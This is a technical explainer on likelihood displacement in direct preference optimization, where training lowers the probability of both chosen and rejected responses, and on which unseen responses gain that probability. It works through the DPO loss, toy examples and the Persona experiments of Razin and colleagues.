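# Where displaced probability mass goes after direct preference optimization

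## What has to gain probability when both responses lose it?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a human or AI rater has marked one response as chosen and the other as rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a separate reward model on such pairs and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward responses with high reward. DPO became popular because it needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples during training.

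DPO training often lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. Other text must then become more likely, and whether DPO has improved the model depends largely on what that text is.

### Probabilities of tokens and of whole responses

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt $x$ and whatever it has written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

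$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Multiplying hundreds of small numbers is awkward, so researchers work with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Log-probabilities are measured in nats, so a token with probability $1/e$, about 0.37, has a log-probability of −1 nat. The probabilities of all the complete responses the model could give to a prompt also sum to one.

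### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the objective that RLHF already used. The model should earn a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another that is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. This objective has a known best solution, in which the model multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that everything sums to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around and solved for the reward:

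$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one compares two of them. The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, which makes the probability that a rater prefers one response a logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference in reward. Writing $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the loss is

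$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell(y^+)-\beta\,\ell(y^-)\big)\right],\qquad \ell(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the log-ratio of response $y$, and $\beta$ times the log-ratio is its implicit reward. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* shows the loss in a few lines of code, which use four numbers per pair: the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the model in training and under the reference model. The loss includes no other responses and constrains only the difference between the two log-ratios.

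The coefficient $\beta$ was introduced as the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the DPO loss, it multiplies the change in log-probability relative to that model to give the reward. When $\beta$ is small, the model has to change its log-probabilities a lot to reduce the loss by a given amount.

### Likelihood displacement

Suppose a model has only three possible responses to a prompt. Before training, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the chosen response, 0.3 to the rejected one and 0.2 to the remaining one. After training, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The chosen response was 1.7 times as likely as the rejected one and is now three times as likely, so the loss has fallen (from 0.69 to 0.44, if $\beta$ is 1), even though the model now produces the chosen response less often.

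In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this likelihood displacement. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses over the training set, even though training has reduced the loss. They also use the term for a single pair whose chosen response has fallen. The definition mentions only the chosen response, but a lower loss on a single pair means a wider margin between the two log-probabilities, so if the chosen response fell, the rejected one fell further.

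Razin and colleagues then distinguish two forms of displacement. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are as preferable as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially less preferable. Both definitions use the chosen response as the point of comparison, so displacement can be catastrophic even if the responses that gain probability are no worse than the rejected one.

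The probabilities of both responses often fall during DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier works for their tendency to approach zero. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both falling in Pythia-410M, a small open model. *ACPO* (2026) reports that in models that handle images as well as text, the chosen response's implicit reward rises briefly and then declines along with the rejected one's. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still listed displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

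The public training log of Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, gives a sense of how much probability both responses can lose. The logged rewards imply that the held-out chosen responses started at an average log-probability of about −254 nats and the rejected ones at about −257. After one pass over the data, the chosen responses had lost roughly 5 nats and the rejected ones 20, while the held-out loss had fallen from 0.69 to 0.53. After three passes, they had lost 45 and 83 nats. By then the model was overfitting, with the held-out loss up to 0.75 and the training loss near zero, so the first pass is the cleaner example of displacement. The finished model was the highest-ranked 7B chat model on two standard benchmarks when it was released, so the outputs that gained probability on that kind of prompt are very unlikely to have been mostly junk.

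The implicit rewards in such logs are easy to misread because they are scaled by $\beta$. The chosen reward ends at −0.86 in the log of Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, a related model, and at −4.52 for zephyr-7b-beta. Judging from the logged values, $\beta$ was 0.01 for the first model and 0.1 for the second, so the average chosen response lost more log-probability in the first (86 nats) than in the second (45 nats). The two runs also differ in learning rate and other settings, so the gap does not measure the effect of $\beta$ alone.

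### How much probability one response can free

Since the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, any loss must be matched by a gain among other responses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) concludes from this that when the chosen and rejected probabilities fall on balance, the mass shifts toward "out-of-distribution" responses. But the sum implies only that responses other than these two gain probability, and those could include close paraphrases of the chosen response, which need not be out-of-distribution.

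With one-word answers the bookkeeping is simple and the amounts are large. Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with single-token responses. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell at its worst from 0.96 to 0.27, averaged over ten runs. More than two thirds of everything the model might say had to go to other tokens. (Where it goes can be alarming: preferring "No" over "Never" often raised "Yes".)

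By the same calculation, responses of ordinary length release almost no probability. Take a response of 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 nat per token. Its probability is $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$. If training lowers its log-probability by 12 nats, its probability drops to about $10^{-92}$, which releases only about $10^{-87}$. A million such responses would release about $10^{-81}$ in total. The held-out responses in the zephyr-7b-beta log were even less likely, typically around $10^{-110}$ before DPO. If only the chosen and rejected responses lost probability, nobody could notice the difference in what the model writes.

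The noticeable shifts in probability are between large classes of responses, and they happen because the responses in a class share next-token distributions. Suppose that for some dangerous request a model opens with "I" 80% of the time, nearly always to refuse, and otherwise with "Sure" or something similar. Suppose DPO then lowers the log-probability of one particular refusal by 12 nats, with half a nat of that drop coming from the opening token. The probability of "I" falls from 0.80 to about 0.49. Every response that begins with "I" becomes less likely, including countless refusals that appear in no training pair, and 0.31 of the total probability moves to responses that begin some other way.

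The position of the drop also matters. A drop on the 150th token directly affects only responses that share the preceding 149 tokens, and together these have negligible probability. It has wider effects only because the model uses the same parameters in every context, so a word that becomes less likely at one point in one response tends to become less likely at similar points in others. The log-probability of the training responses is therefore a rather poor gauge of how much mass has moved, because a drop of twelve nats concentrated in late turns of phrase may leave the model's behaviour unchanged, while a drop of half a nat on an opening word can change it.

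Razin and colleagues saw a shift that large when they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse unsafe prompts. The share of training prompts it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Each individual refusal made up only a negligible part of the total probability of refusing at any point.

### Two averages of the log-ratio

Because probabilities must sum to one, the average log-ratio also has a definite sign, but that sign depends on which model the samples come from. The three-response example shows both cases.

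| Response | Reference model | Trained model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.51 |
| Rejected | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.10 |
| Other | 0.2 | 0.6 | +1.10 |

The average log-ratio is about −0.37 when responses are drawn from the reference model, which gives the log-ratios weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It is about +0.40 when they are drawn from the trained model, where the weights are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6.

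The signs are no accident of these numbers. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]\le\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\log 1=0$$

The sum equals one because the trained model's probabilities sum to one (assuming the reference model gives every response some probability). Over reference samples, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. Over the trained model's own samples, it equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is never negative. On average, training has therefore made the responses the model used to write less likely and the ones it writes now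 more likely. Someone who scores only old responses will tend to see probabilities fall, even when training has gone well.

### The argument that likelihoods should fall

In *From $r$ to $Q^*$*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used the average over reference samples to argue that falling likelihoods are to be expected from DPO. The average is zero at the start of training, when the trained model and the reference are identical, and must be negative once training has changed the model at all. They concede that this constrains only the average over everything the reference model might write, so the chosen responses could be exceptions. But they note that developers commonly fine-tune a model on the chosen responses first and use the result as the reference, as the original DPO paper recommends when the model that produced the data is not available. Samples from such a reference resemble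 the chosen responses, so they argue that the average over the chosen responses should be negative too.

Their experiment with Pythia 2.8B on a dataset of Reddit summaries fits this account. With initial fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of both responses declined while the gap between them widened. Without that step, the rewards of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

A good deal rests on "resemble". Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, restate the argument with an approximation sign at exactly this step. One can replace the approximation with an identity. If $p$ is the distribution that the chosen responses came from, then

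$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The chosen responses fall on average exactly when DPO leaves the model farther from $p$ than the reference model was. If the fine-tuning fitted $p$ perfectly, the first term is zero and they can only fall, but if it stopped short of that, DPO can raise them. The original DPO recipe instead samples both responses in each pair from the reference model. The negative average then covers the chosen and rejected responses together, so the chosen responses can still rise if the rejected ones fall by more.

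Initial fine-tuning on the chosen responses makes displacement more likely, but displacement can happen without it. Razin and colleagues found displacement in base models that had skipped this step. The developers of zephyr-7b-beta did fine-tune first, but on a different dataset from the one that supplied the preference pairs, and the probability of the chosen responses still fell.

There is also some evidence that a fall in the likelihood of chosen responses can be part of a model's improvement. In *Scaling Laws*, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes on the same summarization task and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset. As the likelihood of held-out chosen responses fell, the win rate first rose, then dropped past a certain point. They interpret this to mean that some decline is necessary for improvement but too much does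 harm.

None of this identifies which responses gain probability. In *From $r$ to $Q^*$*, Rafailov and colleagues remark that with a reference model fine-tuned on the chosen responses, DPO will lower the likelihood of all the data "in favor of extrapolated responses", and that this could cause overfitting, but their average does not distinguish between extrapolated responses. Suppose the "other" response in the example is split into a paraphrase of the chosen answer and a harmful answer, each with a reference probability of 0.1. The chosen and rejected responses fall to 0.3 and 0.1 as before, which frees 0.4 of probability for these two. The two averages come to −0.42 and +0.54 whether the paraphrase or the harmful answer takes all of it.

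## Does the DPO loss say where the probability should go?

Averages over all responses leave open which of them gain, and the DPO loss leaves it open as well. For a single pair, let $\rho$ be the probability of the chosen response divided by that of the rejected one. The loss then simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{ref}}}{\rho_\theta}\right)^{\beta}\right),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi(y^-\mid x)}$$

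Training cannot change the reference ratio, so it can lower the loss only by raising $\rho_\theta$. If an update divides the probabilities of both responses by ten, $\rho_\theta$ and the loss stay the same, but nine tenths of the two responses' probability moves to other responses.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and a prompt has three possible responses, one of them unseen, meaning that it appears in no training pair. The table compares two trained policies (a policy is a model viewed as a probability distribution over responses). The last column gives each policy's KL divergence from the reference model, in nats.

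| | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen | DPO loss | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.80 | 0.008 | 0.192 | 0.489 | 0.55 |
| Policy B | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.9495 | 0.489 | 2.02 |

Both policies make the chosen response 100 times as likely as the rejected one, so both have a loss of $\log(1+100^{-0.1})$, or 0.489. Policy A produces the chosen response most of the time, while Policy B produces it one time in twenty and gives 95% of the probability to the unseen response. The loss would be the same for any unseen share strictly between 0 and 1, as long as the chosen and rejected responses split the rest 100 to 1.

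The chosen response's probability can rise from 0.45 to at most 1, a factor of 2.2, so nearly all of the hundredfold ratio has to come from lowering the rejected response's probability. *Rethinking DPO* makes the related point that the loss is lowest when the rejected response's probability is close to zero, regardless of the chosen response's probability.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this freedom likelihood underdetermination. They argue that most research on falling likelihoods has studied the training process and overlooked the flaw in the loss itself. They also note that each DPO update shrinks as the margin widens, regardless of the absolute probabilities. Once the model separates a pair clearly, the loss does almost nothing to restore probability that the pair has lost.

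Two policies can have equal loss without either minimising it. If every label on a pair agrees, the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows and never reaches a minimum. But if raters compared the first two responses many times and preferred the first in 61% of cases, a ratio of 100 would fit the data exactly, and policies A and B would both minimise the loss.

### Whether reward modelling avoids the problem

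Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that RLHF with a separate reward model has less of this freedom. They train against the reward model with a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Their Theorem 4.1 covers the ideal case in which both methods find a true optimum. In that case, every policy that reward modelling plus PPO can produce from a preference dataset also minimises the DPO loss on that dataset, but PPO cannot produce some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss.

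The first half of the proof shows that any policy RLHF reaches from a best-fitting reward model also minimises the DPO loss. A policy's DPO loss equals the reward-model loss of its implicit reward, so it can never be lower than the lowest reward-model loss. The best policy for a reward model that achieves this lowest loss, built with the RLHF formula, reaches the same value. The rescaling term cancels within each pair, so the policy's DPO loss equals the reward model's loss, and the two minima match.

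Xu and colleagues give an example with three actions. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain one pair, in which the first action is preferred to the second. If the trained model gives these two actions probabilities $a$ and $b$, the loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which is at its minimum whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore minimizes the loss. RLHF cannot produce this policy because it multiplies each reference probability by some factor, and the third action's reference probability is zero.

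The whole argument depends on that zero, but a language model never assigns a probability of exactly zero. Language models compute next-token probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each token's score (its logit) and divides by the total, so every probability is positive. If the reference model gave the third action a probability of one in a million, RLHF could come arbitrarily close to (0.1, 0, 0.9), provided the reward model scored the third action high enough. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a score about 1.5 above the first action's would be enough. Such a reward model would fit the data as well as any other, since the third action doesn't appear in any pair.

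*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that RLHF and DPO have the same optima whenever the reward-model loss has a minimiser. The proof uses the fact that every policy is optimal for some reward function (again leaving aside responses with a reference probability of zero). So if the reference model gives every response some probability and the reward model can take any form, the inclusion in Xu and colleagues' theorem is no longer strict. The preference data do not determine a score for the unseen response in RLHF either.

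PPO and DPO still differ in practice. During PPO training, the model generates its own responses, the reward model scores them, and the KL penalty applies to them. In the three-response example, policy B is the RLHF optimum only if the reward model scores the unseen response 0.44 above the chosen one, which is almost as large as the 0.46 gap between the chosen and rejected responses. If the unseen response is bad, scoring it that high is a large and specific mistake. DPO can end at policy B without any separate model having scored the unseen response.

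Xu and colleagues tested the idea on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, using small neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. Each prompt had one best response, and the data covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. After DPO, several responses outside the data were more likely than under the reference model; in one highlighted case, the probability rose from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some of these responses, but PPO, with its KL penalty, still gave them low probability and learned the best responses.

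This is better evidence than the counterexample because the reference probability, 0.11, is well above zero and the policy came from an actual training run. It shows that DPO can raise the probability of an uncovered response by accident, though one small problem cannot show how often this happens.

### Minimisers that favour unseen responses

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) works out an extreme case of how much probability unseen responses could take in principle. It leaves out the prompt, assumes that no response appears in more than one pair, and gives the model a separate parameter for each response. Minimising the DPO loss then sends the ratio in every pair to infinity, whatever the value of $\beta$. The loss is minimised exactly when the total probability of all rejected responses goes to zero while each chosen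 response keeps some probability above zero.

Requiring only that each chosen response have a probability above zero is a very weak constraint. A model could give every chosen response a probability of one in a trillion, put almost all the rest on text that appears nowhere in the data, and still satisfy it. Fisch and colleagues add that $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a solution but cannot rule it out. They think the setting is closer to practice than it looks, because preference datasets usually have only one or a few labels per pair and models have far more parameters than there are pairs.

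In *Scaling Laws*, Rafailov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using linear algebra, without needing infinite ratios. They list the log-ratios of all possible responses to all possible prompts as one vector. Each training pair constrains only the difference between two entries, so a dataset with $n$ pairs places at most $n$ constraints on a vector far longer than $n$. Any change to the vector that preserves those differences preserves the loss. One can therefore obtain infinitely many minimisers by lowering the probability of some training responses in this way and giving the freed probability to responses outside the data (what they mean by "out-of-distribution" here).

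Their proposition requires that some change confined to the training responses leave every difference intact. This is always possible, since one can lower the log-probabilities of all the training responses to a prompt by the same amount. They describe this condition as the harder one to satisfy and suggest conflicting preferences as a case where it holds, but conflicting labels add something else, a minimum at a finite ratio. In their example, the data contain one vote for each of two responses, and a third response is unseen. Every policy that gives the first two equal probability minimises the loss, from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to the limiting case (0, 0, 1).

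### A finite target for the margin

Since DPO rewards an ever larger ratio, an obvious fix is to make it stop at some point. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) for this purpose. They noticed that if raters always prefer one response, the Bradley–Terry model needs an infinite difference in reward, and DPO's optimum gives the rejected response zero probability for any $\beta$. This can easily happen by chance: even if only 80% of raters would prefer a response, a pair with one label looks unanimous. IPO swaps the logistic loss for a squared error:

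$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

The coefficient $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. The IPO loss is lowest when the margin has widened by $1/(2\tau)$ nats relative to the reference model, and it rises if the margin widens further. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tried both losses on three actions, with one comparison for each pair. DPO converged to the top action at every setting of the coefficient, while IPO with strong regularisation stayed close to the reference policy. But every action appeared in those data, so the experiment did not test what happens to unseen actions.

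When there is an unseen response, IPO's finite target still doesn't determine where the probability goes. If $\tau$ is about 0.109, the target is $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. Policies A and B both hit it exactly, so both have an IPO loss of zero. IPO fixes the ratio at 100 but not the two probabilities that make it up.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that infinitely many policies minimise the loss when the reference policy is uniform over three actions and the data cover only two of them. Their proof that IPO has a unique optimum assumes that the data distribution covers every response the reference model might give. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises the same objection, that IPO keeps the ratio of the two responses' probabilities near its reference value without keeping the policy itself near the reference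 policy.

The target may still help in practice, because training stops pushing the model once it reaches the target. In *Scaling Laws*, Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO generally moved models less far from the reference in KL divergence than DPO or SLiC (a similar method with a hinge loss) at the same $\beta$. IPO also seemed less prone to losing quality from too much optimisation.

Guo and colleagues show when the loss would determine where the rest of the probability goes. They split the DPO loss, averaged over all the responses that could appear in pairs, into two parts. One raises or lowers each response's log-probability according to how often it beats the alternatives. The other is a regulariser, which pulls the model's predicted preference between any two responses toward 50:50. If the regulariser covers every possible response, it is zero only when the trained model equals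 the reference model. Ordinary DPO computes the regulariser only on the training pairs, where lowering the probability of both responses by the same factor does not change it.

With the full regulariser restored, any optimum multiplies the reference probabilities of unseen responses by one common factor, so displaced mass would spread over them in proportion to those probabilities. Responses that win more than half their comparisons get a higher factor than the unseen ones, and those that lose more than half get a lower one. Policies A and B both break this rule, because the unseen response has a higher factor than the chosen one (1.92 against 1.78 in A, and 9.5 against 0.11 in B).

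### Which minimiser training approaches

These results describe where training could end up. A real run starts at the reference model and stops after a limited number of small steps. Most minimisers may be far from its path, so we cannot tell from a list of them which one the model will approach. Even when training stops early, the loss does not determine the policy, since policies A and B have the same loss well short of any minimum. But the starting point and the path may still determine which policy the run reaches.

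Suppose each response in the three-response example has its own logit and training uses plain gradient descent. The DPO gradient raises the chosen response's logit, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves the unseen one's unchanged. When the chosen-to-rejected ratio reaches 100, the policy is about (0.969, 0.010, 0.022). The loss is 0.489 again, but the unseen response has fallen from 10% to 2%. RLHF would give the same policy if its reward model scored the unseen response halfway between the other two.

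The same reasoning applies to Fisch and colleagues' setting, which also has one parameter per response. The degenerate minimisers exist there, but gradient descent from the reference model does not move toward them. The chosen responses' logits keep rising while those of unseen responses stay the same, so the chosen responses eventually take all the probability. The kind of displacement that worries Fisch and colleagues can occur only if something connects the training responses to the unseen ones.

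In Fisch and colleagues' second example, a bag-of-words model, each word is drawn independently from a single distribution, so responses that contain the same word share a parameter. They prove that as DPO trains on one pair, probability moves toward strings that repeat whichever word is most over-represented in the chosen response compared with the rejected one.

A model with a vocabulary of four words (the, cat, dog, sat) has one logit per word, shared across positions, and is trained to prefer "the cat sat" to "the dog sat". All 64 three-word strings start at 1.6%. Training raises the logit of "cat" and lowers that of "dog". The probability of the chosen response first rises to 2.2%, then falls as "cat" takes probability from "the" and "sat". When the chosen response is 64 times as likely as the rejected one, its probability is 0.8%, half its starting value, and "cat cat cat" has 49%.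 With the same data, loss and starting probabilities, a model with a separate logit for each string would have the chosen response at 11% and "cat cat cat" at 1.4% when it reached the same ratio.

Neural networks also share parameters, but in less transparent ways. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree with three options at each step. They first fine-tuned it on the chosen path, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to a single pair of paths. All three losses moved substantial probability from the paths in the pair to paths outside it.

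It makes sense that the choice of loss mattered so little, because for one pair, the gradient of any loss that depends only on the margin is the gradient of the margin times a number. That number differs between DPO and IPO, so they differ in how far they move the model and when they stop, but their first step from the reference model is in the same direction. Razin and colleagues therefore analyse all such losses together, assuming only that the loss falls as the margin widens from its initial value. Which responses gain probability then depends on how a step that widens the margin changes the logits of every other token.

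## Which tokens gain, and why can they mean the opposite?

For a single prompt with one-token responses, a few lines of calculus show which tokens gain probability. Razin and colleagues derived this result and ran experiments on the same case with three open models.

A language model computes its next-token probabilities in two stages. A neural network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. The model also stores one vector $W_z$ for each token $z$ in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. The token's logit is the inner product $\langle W_z,h\rangle$ (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results), which is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. The softmax then gives

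$$\log\pi(z\mid x)=\langle W_z,h\rangle-\log\sum_{z'}e^{\langle W_{z'},h\rangle}$$

In a real network, training changes $h$ only indirectly, through the weights that compute it. Razin and colleagues use a simplification called the unconstrained features model, which treats $h$ as free parameters that training adjusts directly, along with the unembeddings.

### How one step changes every token

The sum in the softmax is the same for every token, so it cancels from the margin. With $W_+$ and $W_-$ for the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens, and $d$ for their difference, the margin is

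$$\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi(y^-\mid x)=\langle d,h\rangle,\qquad d=W_+-W_-$$

Gradient descent with very small steps moves each parameter in the direction that widens the margin, at a speed $g$. For DPO, $g$ starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the margin widens, but it is always positive. The parameters change at these rates:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=g\,d,\qquad \frac{dW_+}{dt}=g\,h,\qquad \frac{dW_-}{dt}=-g\,h,\qquad \frac{dW_z}{dt}=0\ \text{ for every other token}$$

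The hidden embedding moves along $d$, which changes the logits of all tokens at once. For a token outside the pair, this is the only effect, and its logit changes at the rate $g\langle W_z,d\rangle$. To get from the logit to the log-probability, one subtracts the average rate of change of all the logits, weighted by probability. That average is the same for every token, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(z\mid x)=g\left[\langle W_z,d\rangle+c\right]$$

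$$c=\left(\pi(y^-\mid x)-\pi(y^+\mid x)\right)\|h\|^2-\sum_{z'}\pi(z'\mid x)\langle W_{z'},d\rangle$$

Razin and colleagues' Theorem 2 (Theorem 5 in its exact form) shows that, among the tokens outside the pair, those whose unembeddings have the largest inner product with $d$ gain the most log-probability.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) concludes that DPO does not update the policy at a response that never appears in the data. Here that is true of an unseen token's own parameters, $W_z$, but the token's probability still changes because $h$ changes.

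The theorem gives the change in a token's log-probability, which is a proportional change. The absolute change is that rate times the token's current probability, so a well-aligned token that starts at one in a billion gains almost nothing at first. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly warns that mass may flow to other outputs, particularly those with high initial probability.

The chosen token gets an additional lift because its own unembedding moves toward $h$:

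$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y^+\mid x)=g\left[\langle W_+,d\rangle+\|h\|^2+c\right]$$

The chosen token loses probability whenever its logit rises more slowly than the weighted average. Expanding this expression, as in Theorem 1 and its exact version, Theorem 4, separates the terms that can lower the chosen token's probability. One is the inner product $\langle W_+,W_-\rangle$, which measures how similar the chosen and rejected unembeddings are. The other is the alignment of the remaining tokens with $d$, weighted by their probabilities. Razin and colleagues conclude that similar pairs cause more displacement.

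That conclusion assumes the other terms stay fixed, and it fails if the two unembeddings are identical, because $d$ would then be zero, $h$ would not move and the chosen token would gain. Displacement requires unembeddings similar enough that moving $h$ along $d$ raises the chosen token's logit only a little, but different enough that it raises some other token's logit a lot.

### A worked example with No, Never and Yes

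Take a model with three tokens and two-dimensional embeddings, trained to prefer "No" to "Never". Let the hidden state be $h=(0.924,\,0.5)$, and let the unembeddings be $(-1,\,4.5)$ for "No", $(-4,\,4.5)$ for "Never" and $(2,\,-4.39)$ for "Yes". The logits are then 1.326, −1.446 and −0.347, which give probabilities of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15.

One can read the first coordinate as how plainly a word answers a yes-or-no question, and the second as how negative or affirmative it is. "No" and "Never" are equally negative, so the second coordinate cancels and $d=(3,\,0)$. Training on this pair therefore moves $h$ toward plain answers, and "Yes" is the plainest of the three.

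The table splits each token's rate of change into the part from moving $h$ and the part from moving the unembeddings. All rates omit the common factor $g$.

| Token | Probability | $\langle W_z,d\rangle$ | From moving $h$ | From moving unembeddings | Total rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.80 | −3 | −0.90 | +0.28 | −0.62 |
| Never | 0.05 | −12 | −9.90 | −1.93 | −11.83 |
| Yes | 0.15 | +6 | +8.10 | −0.83 | +7.27 |

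The weighted average of the inner products is −2.1, so the fourth column is the third plus 2.1. The fifth column is $\|h\|^2$, which is 1.104, multiplied by 0.25 for "No", −1.75 for "Never" and −0.75 for "Yes". Multiplying the total rates by the probabilities gives −0.50, −0.59 and +1.09. These sum to zero, as they must, so "Yes" gains all the probability that the other two lose. The margin still widens because the log-probability of "Never" falls far faster than that of "No".

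The fifth column also shows why the hidden embedding has to change. If $h$ were fixed, only the unembeddings would change, and "No" would gain probability while "Yes" lost it. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, with one pair of single-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding, the chosen token's probability never falls.

These rates describe only the first instant of training. If we follow the same equations further, the probability of "No" falls to about 0.44 by the time the margin has widened by 8 nats, and "Yes" has nearly all the rest. "No" then returns to 0.80 once the margin has widened by about 21 nats. It recovers because its unembedding moves toward $h$ throughout training, which raises its logit more as $h$ grows longer, while the unembedding of "Yes" never changes. So even in this simple model, the displacement looks different depending on when training stops. With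 $\beta$ at 0.1, the DPO loss at the low point is about 0.37, down from 0.69, so a real run could well stop near there.

### The experiments on the Persona dataset

Razin and colleagues ran their experiments with OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements that probe a model's behavioural traits. They used the 1,000 prompts about whether the ends justify the means, each of which asks the model if it would say a given statement.

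They first fine-tuned each model for one pass over the prompts, with labels that rejected the trait. For statements that matched the trait, they picked the label at random from "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". For the others, they picked it from "Yes", "Yeah", "Sure", "Certainly" and "Absolutely". Each DPO run then trained on one prompt and one pair of tokens for 100 steps, with $\beta = 0.1$.

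They did ten runs per pair, each with a randomly selected prompt, and discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step, so that unstable training could not explain the results. That left five to ten runs per pair. They also repeated the experiment on base models without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO instead of DPO.

The set-up trains an 8-billion-parameter model on one preference between two tokens, which rules out several explanations that earlier papers offered for displacement, such as limited model capacity, competition between training examples, and responses with many tokens.

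The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps of a run, averaged over the runs that Razin and colleagues kept.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | DPO after fine-tuning | DPO on base model | IPO after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.85 | 0.88 → 0.01 |
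| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 | 0.07 → 0.06 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.36 | 0.62 → 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 | 0.99 → 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.99 → 0.00 | 0.91 → 0.66 |

The chosen token's probability fell at some point in every setting, though several of the drops with IPO were very small. Razin and colleagues had to use a learning rate ten times lower for IPO to keep training stable, so the smaller drops may partly reflect slower training.

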